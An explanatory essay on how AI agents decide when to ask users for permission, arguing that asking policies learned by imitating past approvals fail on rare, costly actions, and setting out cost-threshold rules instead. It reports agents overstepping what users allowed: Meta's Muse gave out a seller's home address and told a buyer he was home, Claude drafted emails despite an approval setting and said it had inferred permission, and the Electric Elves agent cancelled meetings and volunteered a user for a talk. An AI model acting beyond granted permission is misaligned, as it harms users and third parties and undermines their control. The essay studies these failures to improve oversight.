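# Learning when to ask permission from users' past choices, and why it fails on rare, costly cases

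## Asking permission, and learning from users when to ask

An AI assistant that acts on a person's behalf needs a rule for when to go ahead and when to ask first. It could learn that rule from the user's past choices. Once the user has approved some of its proposed actions and refused others, hundreds in all, the assistant can learn to predict the next answer and ask only when it expects a refusal or cannot tell. Researchers have built assistants on this idea since the early 1990s. The main objection is that it works on everyday requests but fails on the rare ones where a mistake is serious.

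An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks as well as write about them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, define agents by this ability to call and run external tools. An action is a step the agent takes that has an effect outside the conversation, such as sending a message, deleting a file or paying a shop. Before some actions, the agent sends its user a permission request, which the user can approve or refuse. The agent's asking policy is the rule that determines, for each action, whether it goes ahead or asks first. Every agent has an asking policy, even if the policy is to always ask or never ask.

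### One assistant and one sale

Muse is a personal assistant that Meta released in the United States in September 2026. It answers messages, shops and sells things for its user. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Muse checks each proposed action against its saved policies. If none covers the action, Muse sends the user a notification to request approval.

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up at night, replied that Robb was there. Robb was not there and knew nothing about any of this. Muse had earlier asked him for permission, offering the options "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's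 Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Robb chose "Allow Always" and expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta interpreted his choice as permission for Muse to answer all his Marketplace messages with any information he had supplied, including his address.

For any single message in that sale there were four possible outcomes, depending on whether Muse asked and whether the message would do harm.

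| | The action is harmless | The action is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | Robb stops what he is doing to approve "yes, still available", and the buyer waits | Robb is interrupted, and avoids the harm if he refuses |
| The agent does not ask | No cost; this is what the assistant is for | The full harm: a stranger at the door, and a buyer who has made the trip for nothing |

A needless question takes a few seconds, and most messages about a keyboard need no question. Giving out a home address, however, is a costly case, meaning an action that would do far more harm, if wrong, than an interruption. The top right cell is also conditional, because asking prevents harm only if the user reads the request and refuses. A user who approves out of habit is interrupted and still suffers the harm.

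### Where an asking policy comes from

A company or a user can write an explicit rule for when to ask permission. Meta wrote one for shopping, which requires Muse to get separate approval for each purchase, even when the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). A user also sets a rule with a single tap on "Allow Always", and that rule may cover more than the user thinks.

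A designer can also have the agent estimate the expected harm of going ahead and the burden of asking the user, and act without asking when the harm is smaller. Horvitz developed this approach for a scheduling assistant at Microsoft in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*.

Or the agent can learn the policy from the user's past choices by supervised learning, which fits a model to examples whose right answers are already known. Suppose Muse kept an approval log of every action it proposed and Robb's answer to each. A program turns each entry into features, facts about the request that a computer can compare: the type of action, the recipient, the hour, the offered price as a share of the asking price, and whether the message contains an address. Robb's answer (approved, refused, or took over) is the label. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels on as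 many past entries as possible, in the hope that it will also predict well on new ones. The agent goes ahead when the model predicts approval with enough confidence, and asks otherwise.

Using supervised learning to predict what the user would have chosen is imitation, and its target is agreement with the user. In the plain version of the method, a wrong guess about "still available" and a wrong guess about the address each count as one error.

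### The scheduling agents of the 1990s

The idea is older than language models. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, built a calendar program at MIT whose agent learned by "observing and imitating" its user. It stored each thing the user did as a situation paired with an action. The situation's thirty-two features covered the proposed meeting, any meeting it clashed with, and the user's day and week. The actions included accepting an invitation, declining it and asking for another time.

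Faced with a new invitation, the agent looked up the five most similar situations in its memory. Similarity was a weighted sum over the features, and a feature weighed more if its value had gone along with particular actions in the past. Each action found among those five earned a score, with closer situations adding more to it, and the agent predicted the action with the highest score. It also worked out how sure it was:

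confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest past situation with the predicted action, and n₁ is how many of the five had that action and lay within a fixed maximum distance. d₂ and n₂ are the corresponding values for any other action, except that n₂ never exceeds 1. Suppose the user accepted four of the five nearest invitations, the closest at distance 2, and refused one, at distance 6. The confidence that the user will accept is then (1 − 0.5/6) × 1, or about 0.92.

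The agent computes its confidence only from distances and counts, so that confidence would be 0.92 for a routine chat and also for a meeting whose acceptance would wreck a trip abroad. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) addresses this problem outside the learned part of the agent by having the user set two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offers a suggestion; above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking. The user chooses both separately for each kind of action and can set them higher for actions that are harder to reverse. The agent therefore gains autonomy as its predictions improve, but it relies on the user to account for how harmful a mistake would be.

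The case for learning was practical. Maes and Kozierok pointed out that users who write their own rules must notice when a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and update it as their habits change. Most people won't do all this. Rules written by an engineer take a lot of work and aren't tailored to individual users. A learning agent requires little work from the user or the engineer. It also does little at first, which gives the user time to find out how far to trust it.

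Maes and Kozierok tested seven agents on several months of meetings for a made-up research group. Over time, the agents came to predict mostly correctly, with high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of their wrong ones. But the users were simulated, with habits assigned by the experimenters, and Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the learning down. They also noted that the agent can learn only if the user's behaviour is repetitive. Once its memory was full, the agent deleted its oldest examples, which is sensible when habits change but can erase the only refusal it had to learn from.

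*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes a similar assistant, CAP, in real use. From June 1991, a secretary at Carnegie Mellon University used it to manage a faculty member's calendar. CAP learned continually from use, and early experiments concentrated on predicting details such as a meeting's place, length and day of the week, where a bad guess does little damage. The Electric Elves, a set of office assistants from around 2000, went further by letting a learned rule control real people's meetings.

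### How current agents ask

Today's agents mostly use cruder methods than the MIT calendar did. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users set an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, they also tested five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT chat mode, ChatGPT agent mode and Codex, a coding agent. They connected a test email account or a folder where the product allowed it, went through the available settings, gave the agent tasks and checked whether it followed the settings.

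The most common method was to prompt the user for each action. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give approval in advance. Prompts leave the decision with the user but interrupt the user constantly, and earlier research on privacy settings and warnings suggests that people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

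Saved rules cut the number of prompts. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". These are coarse, since one setting covers every email the tool might draft. Even with "Needs approval" on, Claude several times created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their instructions.

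That behaviour belongs to another method, model review, in which a language model decides whether an action may proceed. Codex had this as an explicit option that was off by default and applied to the whole session once the user turned it on. ChatGPT's agent mode gave users no permission settings for the remote browser it works through. Michael and Roesner complain that commercial products push people to extremes, where they either answer a stream of prompts or hand the decision to a reviewer they can neither inspect nor adjust.

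Only one of the 21 proposals, by Wu and colleagues, predicts a user's permissions from a limited set of earlier decisions. Two others turn each "allow" or "deny" into a standing policy that the user can't undo. Michael and Roesner object that this assumes a decision made once holds in all later circumstances. They describe no commercial agent that builds its policy from a user's approval history, but all five agents are closed-source, so their inner workings are hidden. Still, every prompt that a tired user answers adds a labelled example to a log, and a model trained on that log could answer the next prompt instead.

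### The argument against imitation

The case against training that model runs as follows.

1. The best asking policy depends on costs: what an interruption costs, and how much harm follows if the agent acts wrongly.
2. The approval log does not contain those costs. It holds requests and answers.
3. Costly cases are rare, so the log holds few examples of them.
4. Users' answers on those few examples are unreliable.
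5. A model's own doubt does not reliably flag costly cases, so a model that asks whenever it is unsure will still let some of them through.

Therefore an asking policy learned by imitation fails on rare, costly cases.

A model can learn good judgment from a user's past answers even if they don't record how bad each mistake would be, as long as the user took that into account. She approves the small talk and refuses the address, and a model that copied her perfectly would do the same. Imitation fails when the model copies her poorly or when her own answers were careless. Poor copying is a problem in rare cases, because the model has few examples to learn from where it most needs to be right. Careless answers teach the model the wrong preferences. Robb's sale, for example, would be logged as a request that the user approved, and a model trained on that log would learn that he is happy to have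 his Marketplace messages answered.

The premise about doubt rules out an obvious fix, which is to have the model imitate the user's past choices when it is confident and ask permission otherwise. This fix can fail with the MIT confidence formula. A message that gives out an address may share most features with fifty harmless messages the user approved, and the formula would then give it a high confidence score.

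All of these premises except the first are empirical, and they need not hold equally everywhere. The premise that such requests are rare is the easiest to challenge. Muse was downloaded three million times within days of its release, so a request that Robb meets once in his life may come up daily among its users, and a company that pools their logs will have plenty of examples. But pooling doesn't make the users' answers any better. If people tend to approve such requests without reading them, a larger log will contain more approvals given without reading.

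## When asking is worth its cost

A short calculation shows why the best asking policy depends on costs. Suppose an agent's next action has probability p of causing harm of size L, and asking first takes an amount c of time and attention. The reviewer, who may be the user or someone else, refuses a harmful action with probability r, called the catch rate. L and c must be measured in the same unit, such as the burden of one interruption.

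If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c for certain, and the harm still happens whenever the action is harmful and the reviewer lets it through:

loss from asking = c + (1 − r) × p × L

Asking is the cheaper choice when this comes to less than p × L. Take (1 − r) × p × L from both sides, and the rule is:

ask when r × p × L > c, which is the same as p > c/(r × L)

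The product r × p × L is the average harm that a question prevents. The rule doesn't account for reviewers who sometimes refuse harmless actions, which makes asking less worthwhile. It also treats each decision on its own, but an agent whose user doesn't reply must soon decide again, which requires planning over several steps.

Unlike the cost rule, imitation counts both kinds of error equally. Let q be the probability that the user would refuse. Predicting approval is wrong with probability q, and predicting refusal is wrong with probability 1 − q. To be right as often as possible, a model should predict refusal only when q is above one half, regardless of L. If the user refuses all harmful actions and no others, q equals p, and the imitating agent asks only when harm is more likely than not. The cost rule gives the same threshold only if a harm is exactly as bad as two interruptions.

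The 50% threshold is the usual default. Standard learning algorithms use it implicitly because they are designed to maximize accuracy (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). The machine learning library scikit-learn also uses 0.5 by default for two-class problems, though its documentation warns that this is probably not the best choice for the task at hand.

### Ten thousand requests

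Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Each harm is as bad as 5,000 interruptions, and the reviewer is perfect, so r is 1. An agent that never asks agrees with the user 99.9% of the time, but the harm it does is as bad as 10 × 5,000 = 50,000 interruptions. An agent that always asks causes only 10,000 interruptions and no harm. The agent should ask when the probability of harm is above 1/5,000, or 0.02%.

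If the agent can't tell one request from another, each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That is five times the threshold, so the agent should ask about all of them. An assistant that always asks would be very poor, but it would have lower expected losses than one that never asks.

A model that can partly sort the requests does better. Suppose it flags 1,000 requests as suspicious, 9 of them harmful, and treats the other 9,000 as routine, 1 of them harmful. The risk is 0.9% in the suspicious group and about 0.011% in the routine one. The rule is then to ask about the suspicious requests and let the others through. This results in 1,000 interruptions and one harm, for a total loss of 6,000. A model trained for agreement would still never ask, because 0.9% is far below 50%. Making it ask whenever it is less than 95% sure of approval wouldn't change that.

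Agreement with the user's answers also ranks these policies in the wrong order. The agent that asks about the suspicious group interrupts the user for 991 harmless requests and misses one harmful request, so it matches the user's answers only 90.1% of the time. A developer who chose between the policies by that score would pick the one that loses 50,000.

The threshold makes no difference when the model can separate harmful from harmless requests with certainty, because every probability is close to 0 or 1. The argument against imitation therefore applies only where some doubt remains. It also depends on how many harmful requests the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches half of them, the threshold doubles to 0.04%, and always asking costs 35,000. If the reviewer catches fewer than 20%, always asking is worse than never asking.

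### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes from work on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by Chow, concerns systems that may decline to classify an item, or "reject" it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and d for a rejection, Chow's rule is to reject whenever the most probable label has a probability of 1 − d or less, because the expected penalty for labelling the item is then at least d. In the example d is 1/5,000, so the agent should decide for itself only when it is more than 99.98% sure.

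In this simple form, Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every wrong label. Elkan allowed the costs to differ. His threshold is the extra cost of caution when it is needless, divided by the sum of that cost and the saving from caution when it is needed. For an agent, a needless question costs c. A needed question saves L but costs c + (1 − r) × L, for a net saving of r × L − c. The sum is therefore r × L, and the threshold is c/(r × L), as before.

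Elkan's credit card example shows that the threshold can change from one request to the next. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the chance of fraud exceeds about 40%. For a $1,000 payment the threshold is about 4%, so it can be rational to refuse a payment that is very probably legitimate.

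A developer can get such decisions from a model trained on a log in two ways. The first is to change the mix of training examples until the usual 50% threshold gives the right decisions, and Elkan proved how large the change must be. In the example, the developer would keep about 2 of the 9,990 harmless requests, or give each of them about a five-thousandth of its normal weight. The second, which Elkan recommends, is to train on the log unchanged, have the model output probabilities, and compute the decision from those and the costs. The wrong threshold is therefore the easiest fault of imitation to repair, because the developer can replace it and keep the model, provided somebody supplies L and c.

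Horvitz's 1999 scheduling assistant, LookOut, read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Its model had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Each option had one value if the user wanted to schedule something and another if not, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value.

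This produces two thresholds. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.8 if they want it and 0.7 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 if they want it and 0.9 if not. The assistant should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 78%, and act when it is higher. The MIT calendar agents had a similar pair of thresholds, but their users had to choose the numbers by feel. LookOut could compute its thresholds from the values, and its users could change the values or set the thresholds directly. The values also depended on circumstances. An unwanted appointment window does more damage when the user is deep in other work, so LookOut should then need a higher probability before acting.

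*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same structure in earlier work on medicine. It derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat immediately. Both depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's possible effects. Ordering a test corresponds to asking the user, and the test's reliability corresponds to the catch rate.

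### A telephone system that learned from its log

*Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007) combined a log with explicit costs. The log held about 60,000 calls, made over roughly a year, to Microsoft's automated telephone directory, which tried to recognise a spoken name among more than 20,000 and connect the caller. The system connected 45% of callers by itself, while 25% asked for an operator and 13% hung up. A fixed rule passed callers to an operator after too many mistakes.

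Horvitz and Paek replaced that rule with a calculation. For each of the four steps a call could have, they used the log to train one set of models to predict how the call would end and another to predict how long each possible ending would take to reach. The evidence included the speech recogniser's confidence scores and whether the same name kept coming up. At every step, the policy transferred the caller if reaching an operator now would take less time than the expected time left with the automated system, including any later wait for an operator.

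Suppose a caller has a 60% chance of success after 20 more seconds and a 40% chance of needing an operator anyway after 30 more seconds. If reaching and talking to an operator takes 30 seconds, carrying on takes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 seconds on average, so the system should transfer the call now. If operators are busy and it takes 60 seconds, carrying on averages 48 seconds, so the system should keep going. The right decision changes with the operator time even though the prediction about the caller stays the same. A model trained to copy past transfers could not make that adjustment unless it also learned from the length of the queue.

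At the first step, the models predicted the outcome correctly for 86% of calls, 17 percentage points better than guessing from background frequencies. Horvitz and Paek then simulated the policy on recorded calls held out of training. The policy transferred every caller when operators were immediately available, and fewer as the wait grew. Average call times fell for waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds.

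This is good evidence that a policy can learn its probabilities from a log and take its costs from elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about costly cases, because the cost here was time, which the log recorded, and wasted seconds are common and mild. The models also had few examples of some endings: only 37 callers hung up at the fourth step and 12 asked for an operator. For those endings, the models predicted call times no better than background averages did. Horvitz and Paek also assumed that an operator always gives accurate help, which amounts to a catch rate of 1.

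### Language models and the threshold

Language models do not start out with the right threshold for asking. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple predictor was on cases of that kind. The model made its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. GPT-5-mini acted at least half the time once the stated accuracy exceeded 53%. Two other models still handed over more than half of their cases when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. A model's size did not predict whether it tended to act or hand cases over.

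DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as a referral, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, this alone raised the share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%, and letting it reason at length as well raised it to 79%. When they trained it to write out the expected-cost calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not met in training. The calculation was easy to teach, but it depended on the stated accuracy. Without that number, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48–68% of the time at the same fourfold cost.

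In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much an answer would improve the final decision on average, and ask only if that gain exceeded the penalty for asking. For a permission request, the gain is r × p × L. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one of the games, the best fixed confidence threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 when the penalty per question rose tenfold, so a threshold tuned for one penalty was wrong for the other. However, the researchers set the stakes themselves, making a correct diagnosis worth only ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal.

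### Putting a number on the harm

An obvious complaint about all this is that users can't state L. Nobody knows offhand how many interruptions a leaked address is worth.

Doctors face the same difficulty, and they infer the relative harms from patients' choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the odds of cancer are one to four, so his threshold implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. This method works well at 20%, but few people can judge what a risk of 0.02% means to them. It is probably easier to ask users how many needless questions they would answer to avoid one such mistake. If the reviewer never errs, that number is L, measured in interruptions.

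The answer will be rough, so the next step is to find out whether roughness matters. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recommends calculating a model's benefit over a range of thresholds and comparing it with treating everyone and treating nobody. The same check on the 10,000 requests, with L ten times smaller and ten times larger, gives these losses in interruptions:

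| Policy | L = 500 | L = 5,000 | L = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Ask about the 1,000 suspicious requests | 1,500 | 6,000 | 51,000 |
| Always ask | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Asking about the suspicious requests is right in every column, so a user's figure for L can be ten times too high or too low without changing that decision. Asking about the routine requests, however, becomes worthwhile once L passes 9,000, which is less than twice the original figure. The check shows which decisions need a careful estimate of L, though it doesn't provide one. Here, only the decisions about very low-risk requests need that care.

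*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes classifiers that keep the share of rejected cases below a chosen limit, so nobody has to specify how bad an error is. But someone still has to choose the limit, and a limit on questions implies a view of how bad the mistakes are. Horvitz made the same point about users who set thresholds directly.

### Harm to other people

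In Robb's keyboard sale, the mistake also harmed the buyer, who made a wasted trip. A user who calculates L from only his own losses will leave out this kind of harm. If half the harm falls on other people, his threshold for asking will be twice as high as it should be.

Other people's losses are easy to add to L, but it is harder to say who should supply the figure. In a fuller version of their model, Horvitz and Paek treated the organisation that ran the telephone system as the decision-maker and counted a caller's wait as a dollar cost, along with the operator's time and the cost of losing a caller who hangs up. They suggested studying what callers would pay to avoid the frustration, which would at least base the figure on the views of the people who bear the loss. A stranger on Marketplace has no say in the seller's settings, so the figure would have to come from the company or the law.

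Adding to L doesn't make the reviewer better at catching harm either. A user who won't suffer the harm has less reason to look for it, and may well catch harm to others less often than harm to himself. In that case, a larger L justifies more questions, but each one prevents less harm than it seems to.

### Very small probabilities

The objection I would expect from an engineer, that nobody can estimate a probability of 0.02% from a log, is the most damaging one.

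According to the 2018 work on abstaining classifiers, Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors.

The agent only needs to know which side of the threshold a request falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a rejection cost of 0.2, where any probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether 0.88 or 0.96. A suspicious request in the example has a true risk of 0.9%. The agent would still ask even if it underestimated that risk by a factor of 40.

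That margin protects against proportional errors, but a constant bias can eliminate it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that overconfidence shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. If a model puts every risk one percentage point too low, it will ask only when the true risk exceeds 1.02%. It then never asks about the suspicious requests, and the loss returns to 50,000. That error is small compared with those in their experiments, where Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own accuracy by as much as 41 points, though on much less lopsided decisions. The cost rule therefore needs more accurate probabilities than imitation does, and needs them for the cases with the fewest examples in the log.

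### When the harm is enormous

As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so an agent that assigns a huge L to every action will ask about everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. In the rule, this means that L depends on the particular action, and may be very large for sending an address but not for replying "yes, still available".

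Frequent questions also change the other quantities in the rule. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy drops as their workload grows, although it tests the method on simulated people. If the catch rate falls with every extra question, asking about a routine request makes the reviewer worse at catching a dangerous one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) caps the number of questions and penalizes those of little value more heavily. Under a cap, an agent should save its questions for the actions with the highest r × p × L. The cap keeps interruptions bearable, but some actions that the rule would have sent to the user go ahead without a question.

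An agent can also reduce L by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Muse could have told the buyer that the keyboard was available and agreed on a price in principle, but withheld the address until Robb confirmed the sale. It could then have handled most of the conversation without asking permission, because nothing it wrote could have led a stranger to come to Robb's door.

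## The Electric Elves: learned rules, their failures and the planner that replaced them

The cost rule assumes that somebody answers the question. But an office worker may be driving, in another meeting or just slow to reply, and colleagues may have to wait along with the agent. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into this problem in 2000, when they used software agents to manage their own meetings. The first version learned from users' choices when to ask. After it made some embarrassing mistakes, the researchers replaced it with a planner that weighed costs explicitly.

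### An agent for each researcher

Electric Elves gave each user a personal agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered the user to speak at research meetings, ordered lunch and posted the user's location on a web page. It contacted the user through a dialog box on the office computer, a Palm handheld or a mobile phone.

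Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer, but Friday had to guess from clues such as a GPS reading. If the user was late and Friday said nothing, the other attendees sat waiting. If it wrongly told them the user wasn't coming, they might meet without someone they needed.

Scerri and his co-authors call this the problem of adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies how much it decides for itself. Handing a decision to a person, or taking one back, is called a transfer of control.

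### Two decision trees

The team started from CAP, the calendar assistant at Carnegie Mellon, and used the same learning program, C4.5. It builds a decision tree, a series of tests on the features of a case, such as whether a meeting has more than five attendees. Each answer leads to another test or to a prediction. C4.5 chooses tests that separate the training examples by their labels.

Friday needed two decision trees, one for what to do and one for whether to ask the user. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes the dialog box that collected the examples for both. When Friday detected a problem with a meeting, the box explained it and listed remedies, such as delaying by five minutes, cancelling, or announcing that the user would not attend. The user could also tick a box to say whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. The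 chosen remedy was the label for the first tree, and the tick-box answer was the label for the second. In this early version, the first tree used eleven features and the second used twelve. The features included the meeting's time and place, the number of attendees, the user's seniority and current location, and the remedy Friday had predicted.

When the second tree predicted that the user would want Friday to act alone, Friday carried out the remedy that the first tree had predicted. Otherwise, it asked the user.

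This is a more direct way to learn an asking policy than training on an approval log, because users answer a question about the policy itself when they use the tick-box. Their answers can therefore reflect some of their sense of the stakes. For example, a user can let Friday handle small delays and reserve anything involving the boss. But the user has to answer for "situations like this" without knowing which situations the tree will later treat as alike. Robb had a similar difficulty with "Allow Always". The label also contains no costs, just like an entry in an approval log.

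### Promising tests

The first trial lasted two weeks and involved five people. The researchers published results for two of the more experienced users. One had made 20 decisions. Friday predicted all of this user's remedies correctly after the first ten meetings, and the user gave it full autonomy. The other had made ten decisions and tended to pick a different remedy each time. Friday kept making mistakes for this user, who gave it no autonomy. Both reactions were sensible, which suggests that people can judge fairly quickly how reliable an assistant is on everyday decisions.

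A second test used 58 real meetings. In *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues split them at random into 36 for training and 22 for testing, and repeated this five times. The tree that predicted whether users would allow autonomous action usually reached up to 91% accuracy, or 20 meetings out of 22, and more training examples did not improve it. For meetings of medium importance, users' answers sometimes looked inconsistent, although the features may also have missed something that mattered to users. Neither test measured how much harm the wrong predictions would cause.

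### The wait and the time-out

The first serious problem in real use was that Friday waited indefinitely for an answer when the second tree's output was to ask the user. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues explain in *Electric Elves* that users would withhold autonomy for certain decisions and then be unavailable when one came up. The users' colleagues arrived at the meeting room, heard nothing and wasted their time.

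So the team added a time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday took the action that the first tree predicted. This helped, but the limit applied only to decisions that the second tree had reserved for the user. When users were slow to reply, Friday therefore made decisions that they had wanted to make themselves.

Users were often slow to reply, taking five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their office computer and an hour to answer a message on a Palm. Scerri and colleagues later modelled replies as equally likely to arrive at any moment. On that assumption, about 63% of users at their desks would answer within five minutes but only about 8% of users on a Palm would, so a five-minute limit gave people out of the office little chance to answer.

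### Four failures

The team then ran the system around the clock, and Scerri and colleagues list four "dramatic failures". Three of them affected Tambe and Pynadath, who were users of the system as well as its designers.

| What Friday did | Cause | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | The learned rule over-generalised from its examples | Imitation |
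| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | Pynadath did not reply in time, and the time-out forced a wrong choice | One-shot transfer of control |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | Friday applied a learned rule correctly, but ignored the other attendees and did not plan ahead | Imitation of single decisions |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give | The rule over-generalised from a few examples, and a time-out put it into effect | Both |

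One-shot transfer means the agent chooses once between acting and asking, then follows a fixed course. This fault is separate from imitation, because hand-written rules can have it too and learned rules can avoid it.

The cancelled meeting with the director best fits the argument against imitation. The mistake was serious, C4.5 did not account for how serious a mistake would be, and the few dozen meetings used to train the tree probably included hardly any with a director.

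Friday delayed the meeting repeatedly even though it had copied its user correctly. Someone who is nearly ready to leave may well choose "delay 5 minutes", and each delay may have been reasonable by itself, but together they came to about four hours. Unless a feature counts earlier delays, the fiftieth decision looks much like the first, and a more accurate model of the user's individual choices would still choose to delay. The delays also inconvenienced the other attendees, whose views were not among the labels.

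Friday correctly asked Pynadath first about the research meeting, but when no reply came before the time-out, it had to apply the remedy the tree predicted and cancelled the meeting. A short delay would have given Pynadath longer to reply and done much less harm than cancelling. Imitating past choices was partly to blame, since the tree supplied the bad remedy, but the tree had also correctly predicted that Friday should ask, and the time-out overrode that.

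Friday asked Tambe whether he wanted to present, got no reply within five minutes and followed a bad rule, which led to his unwanted presentation. A better rule or a longer wait would have prevented this. Users took about two days on average to decide whether they wanted to present, so a five-minute limit was far too short for that question.

### Strategies instead of a single choice

To replace the time-out, Scerri and colleagues let the agent plan a sequence of moves, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. A means that the agent decides, H that it hands the decision to the human, and D that it changes the arrangements with other people to gain time, usually by delaying the meeting. Under the strategy HDA, the agent asks the user, delays the meeting if no answer comes, and finally decides alone. The sequence stops as soon as somebody makes the decision.

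In this notation, the old system's two versions are H, which waits indefinitely, and H(5)A, which times out after five minutes. The time-out was a reasonable strategy for some meetings, but it was a mistake to use it for all of them.

The expected utility of a strategy is the average value of its possible outcomes. Scerri and colleagues calculate it from four things: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, what it costs to keep others waiting, and what a delay costs and gains. For HA, in which the agent takes over at time T, the formula is:

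value of HA = sum over t up to T of P(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) + P(no reply by T) × (Q_A − W(T))

P(t) is the probability that the user replies at time t. Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the user's decision and the agent's. Each averages over right and wrong decisions, so a small chance of a disastrous mistake can make Q_A very low. W(t) is the total cost of having kept people waiting until t. (The original uses an integral because time is continuous.)

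A delay has a fixed cost, K, for the disruption and moves the meeting further away. If the agent delays the meeting by m minutes at time s, the total cost of a decision at a later time t is W(s) + K + W(t − m) − W(s − m). This adds the team's cost of waiting until s, the cost of the disruption, and the cost of waiting from s to t, which builds up at the lower rate that applied m minutes earlier.

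An invented example shows how the best strategy changes. Suppose Friday must decide whether to cancel a meeting. A right decision earns 50 points, and Friday is right 90% of the time. A wrong decision loses 50 points if the meeting is routine and 500 if it is with the division director. On average, acting alone earns 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40 points for the routine meeting and 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 500 = −5 points for the director's.

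The user always decides correctly, for 50 points. Waiting up to five minutes for an answer costs 5. Delaying the meeting by 15 minutes costs 20, but nobody has to sit in the room during the delay. A user at her desk has a 60% chance of replying in the first five minutes and, if she doesn't, a 90% chance of replying during the delay. For the meeting with the director, this gives:

HA = 0.6 × (50 − 5) + 0.4 × (−5 − 5) = 23

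HDA = 0.6 × (50 − 5) + 0.4 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−5) − 5 − 20) = 34.8

The table also includes the same calculation for a routine meeting, with the user either at her desk or away from the office. When she is away, the two chances of a reply fall to 10% and 25%.

| Strategy | Routine meeting, user at desk | Director's meeting, user at desk | Routine meeting, user away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: act at once | 40 | −5 | **40** |
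| HA: ask, then act | **41** | 23 | 36 |
| HDA: ask, delay, then act | 36.6 | **34.8** | 20.3 |

Each column has a different best choice, although Friday is 90% sure of its decision in all three. A rule based only on confidence must treat them the same way. The old five-minute time-out is best in the first column but loses about 12 points in the second.

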